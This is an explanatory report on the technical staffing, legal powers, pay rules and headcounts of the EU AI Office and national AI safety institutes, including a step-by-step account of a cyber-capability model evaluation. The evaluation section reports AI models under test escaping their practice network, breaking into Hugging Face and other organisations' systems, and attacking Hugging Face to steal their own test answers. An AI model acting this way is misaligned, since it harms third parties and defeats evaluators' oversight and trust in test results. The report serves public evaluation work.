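# Technical staffing of the EU AI Office and the AI safety institutes of Japan, Korea, Canada and other countries

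## What these bodies do and why they need evaluation specialists

Several governments have set up bodies to find out how dangerous advanced AI models might be. Most are AI safety institutes, which test models or study their risks and usually cannot enforce rules. Japan, Korea, Canada, France, Singapore and India each have one. The European Union has the AI Office, a directorate of the European Commission. It implements the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It also supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

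All of these bodies depend on technical staff, meaning people who build, run or interpret tests of AI models, as opposed to lawyers, policy officers and administrators. Several governments report trouble hiring technical staff.

### A model evaluation, step by step

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluation might test whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic that set off a debate about cybersecurity in 2026, can break into a company's computer network without human help. The practice network and scores below are illustrative, but the difficulties are real.

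The team first has to get access to the model. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected technology partners and security companies. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, only the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had been able to test it directly, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. What the team can test also depends on the kind of access it gets. Through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, the team sees only the model's answers. With the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, it can also look inside the model and remove safeguards. If the company leaves its filters on, the model may refuse to attack anything, and the test then measures the filters instead of the model's ability. The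 team therefore needs an engineer who knows what access to ask for, and someone who can keep the model secure, since a strong hacking model is dangerous if the wrong people get it.

The team next needs tasks for the model. It can use an existing set of hacking exercises, but if they are public, the model's training data may include the solutions. To write a new exercise, the team builds a small replica of a company network, leaves weaknesses in it, and hides a secret string of characters on the last machine. A human expert then has to solve the exercise to confirm it is solvable and measure how long it takes. This work calls for a penetration tester, a specialist who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, while a test of biological risk would call for a biologist.

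To run the test, engineers write a harness, software that passes the model's commands to the practice machines and returns the results. They decide how many commands the model may issue in each attempt, and they repeat the attempt many times. A poor harness or too low a limit on commands makes a model look weaker than it is. Engineers also have to keep the model inside the practice network, which leading companies failed to do in 2026. In July, OpenAI models under test exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests, according to Boursorama's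 *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Public bodies that test such models face the same risk. The Commission is building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise, and it needs people to design and guard them.

Each attempt is graded on whether the model returns the secret string. But a model that got through four machines out of five is much closer to success than one that never got past the first, so a security specialist also reads the logs of failed attempts. The logs also show whether the model cheated. The Next Web reported at the time that the OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face to steal the hidden answers to their own test. The final score alone would be unreliable for such an attempt.

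Someone then has to interpret the results. Suppose the model fails all ten attempts. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 26%. So a model that fails ten times might still succeed one time in four, which is a serious capability for an attacker who can keep trying. After 100 straight failures, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3%. Judging whether the practice network resembles a real one, with staff who notice an intruder, or whether a better harness would have turned failures into successes takes experience of networks and of models, because statistics cannot answer these questions.

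Much of a public evaluator's work is checking tests that it did not run. The AI Act puts the first duty to assess large-scale risks on the companies, which report their own results. A reviewer needs to know which version of the model the company tested, how many attempts it allowed, whether the safeguards were on, and what result would have led it to hold the model back. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Three civil society groups complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and said the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power (summarised in Uuk, 2026,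 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Reviewers who have built such tests know which shortcuts to look for, while officials without that background can do little more than check that a report is complete.

The AI Office looks for similar qualities in the outside evaluators that companies engage. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) calls for knowledge of the subject area, skill in evaluation, and freedom from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence, all of which the Office's own evaluators also need.

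### The AI Office and its powers

The AI Office is part of the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), not a separate agency. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 92* goes back to a Commission decision of 24 January 2024 and treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, covering subjects from robotics to health, plus a Lead Scientific Advisor and an adviser on international affairs. The most relevant unit here is A.3, AI Safety, which oversees the most capable models. The Next Web reported that the unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, while the Commission says the whole Office has more than 125.

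The Act calls these most capable models "models with systemic risk" because they could cause large-scale harm. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the risks: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, loss of human control over models, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. Providers of these models have had to assess and reduce such risks since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, when four powers took effect.

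Under Article 91, the Commission may request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so if the provider's information was not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to evaluate the model.

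Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how the Commission can request access to a model for evaluation. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions. It may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model answers) and throughput (how much it can process in a given time). Access can extend to the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off logging, so that the company cannot follow the test. Everything it requests must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The Commission therefore needs people who know, before the test begins, what the test will require, because omitting something essential delays the evaluation and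 asking for too much invites a legal challenge.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so that power, at least, depends on the Office's ability to evaluate. A provider can also offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them binding.

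Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is the same whether a company breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a requested measure. Before it is fined, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, outside technical experts it engages may normally read the evidence on the Commission's file without redactions, though not the Commission's internal documents. Any evaluation the Commission relies on therefore has to withstand review by the company's experts. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

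The European Commission says on its AI Act Service Desk that its first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues", in which the Office discusses risk assessments with providers. It keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The Office also needs technical staff for the dialogues, since providers send engineers.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It sent them on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. An article on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*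 (2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", a provider that fails to comply risks a fine. The Act has a voluntary form of request for certain AI systems, as Mondaq explains, but Article 91 has no such form for models.

The Commission sent companies two sets of questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told TVN24, in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that one set, on safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and the other, on copyright and training data, went to about twenty. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered the security of the models, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring once a model is on the market. A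 lawyer can judge most of the copyright answers, but judging the safety answers takes people who know what a sound evaluation looks like.

Virkkunen told TVN24 that models have become so advanced that evaluating them is increasingly hard, and that the work takes talent, expertise and enough time. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur that Uuk summarises. It asked how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

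### Institutes that advise and test

AI safety institutes normally test models by agreement with the company. This can work well. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos this way when the Commission, whose enforcement powers were still months away, could not get access. But a company can also decline or offer narrower access, and the institute cannot threaten it with a fine.

The table lists the bodies covered here. Only the AI Office has powers of enforcement over model providers.

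| Body | Founded | Host | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | 2024 | European Commission, DG CONNECT | Implements the AI Act; supervises and evaluates general-purpose AI models |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Writes guidance on testing methods; coordinates work across government |
| Korea: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Evaluates models and researches their risks |
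| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department | Funds and carries out research on the risks of advanced AI |
| France: National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | 2025 | No separate organisation; two government departments steer it | Coordinates the testing work of existing state bodies |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Researches testing methods and safeguards |
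| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Runs research projects with universities and other partners |

The bodies also work together. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members develop common approaches to evaluation methods. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. A small institute can borrow a method from a larger one through such a network, but it still needs its own staff to run the test and interpret the result.

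### Kinds of evidence on staffing

Outsiders learn about the staffing of these bodies from six kinds of source. Employment rules set out pay, contract lengths and nationality conditions precisely, but they show only what an employer may offer, not who applied or who turned the offer down. Official headcounts come from the employer and often cover the wrong group. For example, the figures of 125 for the whole AI Office and 36 for its AI Safety unit are not counts of people who can run an evaluation.

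Testimony can explain why a post stayed empty, but the people who give it often want something, as did the five members of the European Parliament who wrote to the Commission in May 2026 about the AI Office's resources. Case reports describe a single failure closely but rarely isolate its cause. For example, the Commission waited a long time for Mythos, but a fully staffed Office would also have had to wait for Anthropic's consent. Contracts and tenders record what a body buys from outside, but it may buy because it lacks staff or because a specialist firm does the job better. Comparisons with the British and American institutes show what other arrangements can achieve, but those institutes differ from the AI Office in pay, budget and legal duties, so it is hard to attribute a difference in staffing to any one of these.

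## The EU's employment rules: pay, contracts, nationality, languages and place of work

The AI Office is a directorate of the Commission and hires under the law that covers staff in every EU institution, the European Union's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)* (1962). The EU has amended this law more than 160 times, often only to update pay. Its Staff Regulations cover permanent officials, and its Conditions of Employment of Other Servants cover people on contracts. The Commission can adopt decisions that fill in the detail, but it cannot change the law without the European Parliament and the Council.

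An outside specialist who joins the Office on a contract usually becomes either a contract agent or a temporary agent. Contract agents are divided into four function groups, with group IV as the graduate level. Temporary agents hold the same grades as permanent officials and generally earn more, but they can only fill vacant posts on a list attached to the institution's budget. The Commission pays contract agents from a general sum, so a department that has money but no vacant posts can still hire them.

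### The July 2026 call

In July 2026, shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission invited applications for contract-agent jobs enforcing the AI Act. DG CONNECT estimated that it would have about 40 openings in 2027 (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026).

The Commission made the jobs subject to the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, which the EU had still to approve. It also reserved the right to change, postpone or stop the recruitment, so people who applied by the deadline, midday on 8 September 2026, could not be sure the jobs would go ahead.

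The Commission sought four kinds of recruit for the 40 jobs: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Only the technology specialists would build benchmarks and run evaluations, and they would also investigate suspected infringements, follow the market and deal with companies. Operations specialists would track correspondence with providers, prepare briefings and help with procurement. The Commission did not divide the 40 openings among the four profiles, or between the two units that would take most of the recruits, A.2 (regulation and compliance) and A.3 (AI Safety).

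The technology profile is broad, with ten sub-profiles. Some are close to model testing and cover safety specialists who know red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), security specialists who can assess a model's offensive abilities, software engineers, and experts in risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. Others are for auditors, project managers, forecasters and social scientists. The Office has work for all of them, but not all of them can necessarily run evaluations. The number of technical staff the call could bring in is therefore lower than 40, and probably much lower.

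The Commission set no minimum experience for technology specialists, but it asked legal officers for two or three years, depending on their degree. The law requires contract agents in function group IV to have a university degree of at least three years or, where the interest of the service justifies it, professional training of an equivalent level. The training option may matter for security specialists, some of whom learned their trade at work.

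The first contract lasts one year, starting with nine months of probation. The Commission can then extend it to a total of six years at most, because the jobs come under Article 3b of the Conditions of Employment, which covers "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", and Article 88 limits such staff to six years in an institution. Contract agents in EU agencies, delegations and certain offices can eventually get permanent contracts, but the AI Office, despite its name, is an ordinary directorate.

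Contract agents in function group IV can try to become officials by entering the institution's internal competitions after three years of service, but the Commission may open these to Article 3b staff only in exceptional cases. The competitions lead to posts no higher than AD6, the second of the usual entry grades for graduate officials. Contract agents may fill no more than 5% of the appointments made each year to the function groups concerned. An evaluator who joins in 2027 therefore has to assume that the job will end by 2033.

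### From application to contract

Candidates first had to register with the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which runs selection for the EU institutions, through CAST, its permanently open procedure for contract agents. They then had to fill in a separate form for DG CONNECT, which will consider only people who are also in EPSO's database.

DG CONNECT keeps the forms in its own database and searches it whenever a job falls vacant. It may then invite the best-matching candidates to take EPSO's computer-based multiple-choice test, attend an interview, or both. Candidates did not need a test result to apply, but they must pass the test before the Commission can recruit them. The Office can use the interview to assess whether a candidate has the skills for the particular job. Being invited or passing the test does not oblige the Commission to offer a contract.

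Successful candidates still have to show their diplomas, provide character references, prove that they have met any military service obligations, and pass a medical examination. Rules on conflicts of interest also apply.

The procedure has no timetable. Since the openings are spread over 2027, someone who applied in September 2026 could receive an invitation after four months, after more than a year, or never. It appears to be a standard DG CONNECT procedure rather than one designed for AI specialists. The instructions describe the database as a list of people who want to work for "the Platforms directorate", another part of DG CONNECT, so officials probably adapted the text from an earlier call.

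### How the rules fix pay

A table sets contract agents' pay by function group, grade and step. The duties of the job determine the function group, and the recruit's qualifications and experience determine the grade within it. Each grade has seven steps, and an agent moves up one step every two years.

The Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (2025) lists the pay rates that took effect on 1 July 2025. At the first step, a contract agent in function group IV earns basic pay of €4,449 a month in grade 13, €5,034 in grade 14, €6,445 in grade 16 and €8,250 in grade 18, the highest grade.

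Article 89 of the Conditions of Employment allows the Commission to recruit Article 3b staff into any grade of their function group. In choosing the grade, it may consider the labour market as well as the person's qualifications. The relevant labour market is the one "prevailing in the Union", so salaries in San Francisco or London are not the benchmark. Recruits must start at the first step of their grade.

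The European Commission set its own rules for contract staff in *Commission Decision of 16.10.2017 on the general provisions for implementing Article 79(2)* (2017). The European Defence Agency has separate staff rules, but its *Remuneration* (2025) shows how experience can translate into grades. It puts people with less than five years' experience in grade 13, those with five to 17 years in grade 14, and those with 17 years or more in grade 16. On that scale, an engineer with 16 years' experience starts on the same pay as one with five. This suits a career civil service better than machine learning, where an engineer with six years' experience may be one of the most senior people in a speciality.

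Managers cannot pay more than the salary table allows for a grade, and the law does not provide for a market supplement. Pay consists of a basic salary, family allowances and other allowances. The allowances in the 2025 update cover such things as children, schooling, travel, moving to a new post and shift work, but none is for scarce skills. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer for its article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that the rigid scales leave little flexibility to attract people from the private sector.

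Pay also rises slowly after recruitment. Someone who starts in grade 14 and stays six years reaches the third step, €5,246, which is 4% above the starting salary, not counting annual updates. Contract agents on the longer-term contracts used in agencies can move up a grade after two years if their superiors select them. The chapter on Article 3b staff provides only for the automatic step.

The EU updates the whole salary table once a year by a formula. The 2025 increase was 3.0%, according to the *2025 Annual update* (2025) by Union Syndicale, a staff union. Of this, 2.5 points reflected the cost of living in Belgium and Luxembourg, and 0.5 points the change in the purchasing power of national civil servants. The formula is meant to keep EU salaries in line with those of national civil servants in a sample of ten member states, so pay rises at AI companies do not affect it.

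### A machine-learning engineer's take-home pay

Suppose a Polish machine-learning engineer with five years' experience moves from Warsaw to Brussels to become a technology specialist. She is single, has no children and has never lived in Belgium. If the Commission grades her as the European Defence Agency would, she enters grade 14 at the first step.

She also receives an expatriation allowance. The EU Jobs Aggregator's *How EU Salaries Work* gives the rate as 16% of basic salary for staff who work outside their own country. For her that is €805 a month, above the official minimum of €715.

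| Monthly item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay, grade 14, step 1 | €5,034 | Official pay table |
| Expatriation allowance | + €805 | 16% of basic pay |
| Pension contribution | − €655 | Estimate: 13% of basic pay |
| Health and accident insurance | − €90 | Estimate: 1.8% of basic pay |
| Unemployment insurance | − €19 | Legal formula: 0.51% of basic pay above €1,290 |
| EU tax and solidarity levy | − €320 | Estimate |
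| **Take-home pay** | **about €4,750** | |

She pays tax to the EU instead of national income tax on her salary. The tax is progressive, and the estimate is based on her salary falling in the 8% and 10% bands after deductions for her contributions and expenses, and on the expatriation allowance being tax-free. If the allowance were taxable, she would take home about €80 a month less, and a pension rate one percentage point higher would reduce her pay by about €45. The total is therefore reliable to within about €100 or €150, which is close enough to compare it with a company's offer.

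She would take home about €57,000 a year. Because the tax is low, she would keep more than she would from the same gross salary in most member states, so comparing gross salaries understates what the Commission offers. Her pay would still include no shares or bonus.

Her grade affects her pay more than any of the estimates do. With slightly less than five years' experience, she would enter grade 13 and her basic pay would be €585 a month lower. Her family situation matters even more. If she had a partner and two young children, she could receive €527 a month for each child and a household allowance of at least €241, almost €1,300 in total. According to EU Jobs Aggregator, monthly net pay can differ by more than €2,000 between two officials of the same grade and step, depending on family and place of work. A mid-career parent is thus paid considerably more than a single engineer in her twenties,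 even if they do the same work.

The short first contract may reduce the help she gets with moving. The Commission reimburses removal expenses for staff on contracts of at least 12 months, so she qualifies. But the installation allowance, a payment for settling in a new place, depends on expected length of service. Someone expected to stay one to two years receives a third of the full rate, and only those expected to stay at least three years receive all of it. If the Commission goes by her one-year contract, she gets a third, although she may end up staying six years.

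If the Commission does not renew an AI Office employee's contract and she cannot find work, she can claim an unemployment allowance of 60% of her basic salary for the first 12 months, with a ceiling after six months. She can draw it for at most a third of the time she worked, so one year at the AI Office entitles her to at most four months.

### The temporary-agent alternative

The same engineer would earn more as a temporary agent. The lowest usual grade for graduates, AD5, starts at €6,153 a month, 22% above her salary as a contract agent. AD7 starts at €7,876 and AD8 at €8,911.

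*Make a Difference* (2025), the European Commission's notice for a team leader in unit A.2, shows how the Commission uses these grades. The Commission filed the job under "Information Technology", but it was for a lawyer who would supervise legal and policy officers and technical experts working on the requirements for high-risk AI systems and on how the AI Act fits with product safety law. The notice is therefore evidence about the terms for temporary agents, but not about the supply of engineers.

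| | Technology specialist, July 2026 | Team leader, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Contract agent, function group IV | Temporary agent, AD grades |
| First contract | 1 year | 1 to 3 years |
| Longest total stay | 6 years | 5 years |
| Starting basic pay per month | From €4,449 (grade 13) | €6,153 (AD5) by default, at most €8,911 (AD8) |
| Minimum experience | None stated | 5 years, including 4 in a leading role |
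| Selection | EPSO registration, form, test and interview | CV, form and interview |
| Who comes first | No stated priority | Officials and people who have passed an EU competition |

The Commission asked that its team leader have a master's degree in law, at least five years of legal experience after qualifying, and four years leading a team or in a similar role. By default, an outside candidate who met these requirements would start at AD5, unless the EU had held or planned a competition in the field at another grade. The Commission could grant AD6 or AD7 after considering the needs of the service, the labour market for that kind of specialist and the person's experience. It reserved AD8 for "very exceptional circumstances".

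The heading of the notice, however, gives a grade range of AD5 to AD12. The wider range is probably for officials who transfer from another EU post and keep their grade. At current rates, an AD12 official would have earned at least €14,604 a month in the same job, more than twice what an outsider on the default grade would have earned. Officials also had priority. The Commission first advertised the post inside the EU institutions and told people on its competition lists about it, and it could hire a temporary agent only if none of them was the best fit.

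The Commission itself set some of these limits. The law allows contracts of this kind to run for up to four years and be renewed once for up to two, six years in all, but the Commission offered no more than five. The notice bases both the contract length and the choice of grade on a 2013 Commission decision, which the Commission could change without asking the Parliament and the Council to amend the law. However, the EU's budget authorities must approve any increase in temporary-agent posts, because each of these agents fills a post on the budget list.

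### Nationality

Both notices require applicants to be citizens of an EU member state, regardless of where they live. A Spanish researcher in California can apply, as can someone with both Irish and American citizenship, but an Indian researcher who has worked at a Paris laboratory for ten years cannot.

The law on nationality is less strict than the notices. Article 82 of the Conditions of Employment requires a contract agent to be a national of a member state "unless an exception is authorised". Article 12 has the same clause for temporary agents, and Article 28 of the Staff Regulations has it for officials. For contract and temporary agents, whoever the institution has authorised to conclude employment contracts can make an exception. The Commission can therefore hire a specialist who is not an EU national without changing the law.

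The clause does not limit exceptions to particular posts, cap their number or list the grounds on which the Commission may grant them. The same articles direct the institutions to recruit from among nationals of the member states, which suggests that exceptions should be rare. A temporary agent who loses EU citizenship during a contract must leave unless the Commission authorises an exception.

The two notices do not mention the clause, and the law does not show whether the Commission has ever used it for a technical post. In the May 2025 notice, the Commission said it could recruit only EU citizens as temporary agents. A foreign evaluator who read that would reasonably conclude that applying was pointless. The clause would probably affect recruitment only if the Commission approached such people itself or announced that it was willing to make exceptions.

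The EU recruits "on the broadest possible geographical basis", but it may not reserve posts for any nationality. If it finds an unjustified imbalance between nationalities, it can take corrective measures, though it must still choose on merit. In 2025 the Commission encouraged applicants from 15 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Baneth told Transformer that he doubted there was a hard-coded requirement to balance nationalities and thought an unspoken political wish for diversity was more likely.

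### Languages and place of work

Staff must have a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another, which only has to be good enough for the job. In the team-leader notice, the Commission set these levels at C1 (advanced) and B2 (independent) on the European scale.

Most EU engineers easily meet the second-language requirement, since they speak their mother tongue and use English at work. The requirement is harder for Irish applicants who speak only English. Contract agents on the longer-term contracts used in agencies must show that they can work in a third language before they get a permanent contract. This does not affect the AI Office's recruits, who cannot get permanent contracts under Article 3b.

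The place of employment is Brussels in both notices. The Commission advertises flexible working and possible telework, but it did not offer technology specialists a choice of city. The pay rules would allow the Commission to choose another location for the AI Office and its staff. They multiply the salaries of staff in other countries by a coefficient that reflects local prices: 113.6% in France, 113.2% in the Netherlands, 112% in Munich and 87% in Varese, in northern Italy. If the Commission opened a team in Paris, an engineer in grade 14 would have basic pay of about €5,719 a month before tax.

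### Other ways in

Permanent officials usually enter through open competitions. A selection board tests the candidates and draws up a list, from which the institution fills vacant posts. Officials normally start between AD5 and AD8. The institution may also hold competitions for AD9 to AD11 and, exceptionally, AD12, but these recruits may make up no more than 20% of the year's appointments to the AD group. AD9 starts at €10,083 a month, about twice the contract agent's pay in the example.

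Article 29(2) of the Staff Regulations offers a faster route by letting an institution, in exceptional cases, recruit an official without a competition for a post that requires special qualifications. The usual AD8 limit on recruitment grade is "without prejudice" to this article, so the Commission could apparently offer a higher grade as well. Designing tests for models that may help with cyberattacks seems a fair candidate for this exception. But the recruit would become a permanent official, so the Commission would be committing to one person for a whole career in a field that changes every few months.

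National governments can also lend staff. A seconded national expert works at the Commission under separate Commission rules instead of the Staff Regulations, and remains an employee of the home administration. Governments that pay their specialists well could lend the AI Office people it could not afford to hire. But governments need these specialists too, because they also have to enforce the AI Act and investigate cases jointly with the Office.

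Under Article 5 of the Conditions of Employment, the Commission can engage special advisers for their special qualifications, regularly or for a set period, even if they have a paid job elsewhere. A professor of computer security could, for example, advise on the design of a test without leaving the university. This arrangement suits a few days of advice better than the daily work of building test software and reading logs.

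### Barred or put off

Eligibility rules can exclude people who want the job. An engineer with an Indian passport, for example, cannot join unless the Commission makes an exception. Low pay, short contracts and having to work in Brussels only make the offer less attractive, and how much they matter depends on a person's other options. A salary of €4,750 a month after tax may look like a sacrifice to an engineer with an offer from OpenAI but a pay rise to a postdoctoral researcher.

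According to Transformer, the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the AI Office in two rounds of hiring in 2024. The pay table and the citizenship rule already applied to them, so these conditions did not make recruitment impossible. They may still have affected who joined, for example by attracting more early-career specialists than experienced evaluators.

Settling that would require figures on how many applicants had run evaluations before and where those who refused an offer went instead. Even the effect of the citizenship rule depends on more than the law, because the rule makes the AI Office lose only those foreign specialists who would have accepted the pay, the contract and the move to Brussels.

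## How many people the AI Office has: official counts and outside estimates

A Commission official put the AI Office's staff at about 145 in early August 2026, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news article. About half worked in the two units that enforce the AI Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for unit A.2 (regulation and compliance) and unit A.3 (AI Safety) in late July. Counts of the AI Safety unit alone range from 35 to a little over 40 people, and the number of those who could run a model evaluation can only be estimated.

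### From a plan for 100 to a staff of 145

The Commission first told member states that the Office would need about 100 people. Euronews (2024) reported in February that the Commission planned to transfer 20 of them internally and recruit 80 from elsewhere. Denmark, Finland, Sweden and other countries asked how the Commission would redistribute its money to pay for this, and wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it was not counting on any additional financing in the EU's long-term budget, which runs to 2027.

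By the end of May the planned number had grown. The Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Office would employ more than 140 staff when it started work on 16 June. The Office did not come close to that in 2024. An older Dutch version of the European Commission's web page about the Office also gives the 140 in the future tense, so the number was a target, not a headcount.

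Voss (2024) wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* that the Office had only about 85 staff in December 2024, some 30 of whom were working specifically on the AI Act. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who followed the negotiations on the Act for his political group, was campaigning for more staff and had a reason to choose a low number, but his figure of 85 fits the official figures that came later. In December 2024 the Commission was still recruiting from the calls for technology specialists and administrative assistants that it had opened in March, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024).

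About a year after the launch, the Commission counted "more than 100 experts" at the Office, according to *The European AI Office* on data.europa.eu. Transformer reported more than 125 staff in the autumn of 2025. By the middle of 2026, the Office had more than 140 staff, two years after the Commission had announced that number. Commissioner Virkkunen gave the new total in a written reply to an MEP's question, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

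| Date | Whole AI Office | AI Safety unit | Plan or count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about 100 | – | Plan | Euronews |
| May 2024 | more than 140 | – | Plan | Law Society Gazette |
| December 2024 | about 85 | – | Count by an MEP | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | more than 100 | – | Official count | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | – | Press report | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | more than 140 | over 40 | Official count | Pisonero Hernández |
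| Late July 2026 | – | 36 | Press report | The Next Web |
| Early August 2026 | about 145 | about 35 | Official count for the Office, outside estimate for the unit | Dagens PS |

Most of the differences in the column for the whole Office come from growth and from the two early plans, but one comes from the European Commission's failure to update a figure. Its current English web page still says "more than 125", even though the Commission revised the page after 7 May 2026, when Virkkunen's total was probably already true. "More than 125" is correct for an office of 145, but anyone who relies on it will conclude that the Office stopped growing in 2025.

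### Why the counts of the AI Safety unit disagree

Virkkunen gave the highest figure for the AI Safety unit, saying that over 40 people worked there and that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She was replying to Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP. After the news about Anthropic's Mythos, he had asked how many officials were working on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them.

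A few weeks later The Next Web put the unit at 36. Several people may have left in between. Virkkunen may also have counted posts that the Commission was about to fill, or people on loan from national governments, while journalists may have left out administrative staff. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. Her number carries the authority of a formal answer to Parliament, but the question was whether the Commission had enough capacity, and a larger unit made her answer look better. The 35 in Dagens PS deserves the least weight, because it is an outsider's estimate.

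The combined figure of 71 allows a rough check. If the AI Safety unit had 36 people in late July, A.2 had 35. If the safety unit still had at least 41, A.2 had at most 30. Both splits are plausible, and the difference of about five people is too small to change any conclusion about whether the unit is large or small.

The number of technical staff matters more but is less certain. If Virkkunen's description was accurate, a majority of the unit's 41 staff, or at least 21 people, had technical backgrounds. A figure in the twenties is plausible because the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the whole Office in 2024, though some of them may have joined other units or left. The rest of the unit does other work. In August 2025, for instance, the European Commission (2025) advertised a job in the unit for an administrative agent in function group II, two levels below the graduate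 group.

Someone with a technical background may also lack experience evaluating models. A person who spent ten years defending company networks can help design a realistic practice network and read the logs of an attack, but may never have written the software that connects a model to that network. The number of experienced evaluators is therefore probably below 21, and only the Commission could say by how much.

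The unit's headcount leaves out some technical help. According to Pisonero Hernández, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) supports DG CONNECT and its own cybersecurity unit. Some journalists have also treated the count of 36 as covering a much larger job than the unit has. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, presents 36 officials as the whole enforcement team at European level and concludes that companies need only worry about complaints for now. That leaves out the 35 or so people in A.2 and the national authorities, which supervise most AI systems, including many that the article's Czech readers would use.

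### Announced posts and filled posts

Between autumn 2025 and July 2026, the Commission announced or the press reported four staff increases of 35, 53, 38 and about 40 people. Together these total about 166, which would more than double the Office. The real increase is much smaller, because some announcements overlap and the Commission has not filled most of the posts.

The Office had more than 125 people when it planned to hire 35 more by the end of 2025, which would have brought it to about 160. In August 2026, almost a year after it made the plan, it had about 145, an increase of fewer than 20. It may still have hired 35 people if many of them replaced people who left.

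In November 2025 the AI Office was planning to hire another 53 people, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service. They were to handle the centralised enforcement of the AI Act and manage a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The new work came from the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed that month and on which the EU institutions reached political agreement in May 2026. The omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as Christoph explains, and of AI built into very large online platforms. Because the 53 posts were meant for these added duties, the people who evaluate the most capable models may get little relief even if the Commission fills them all.

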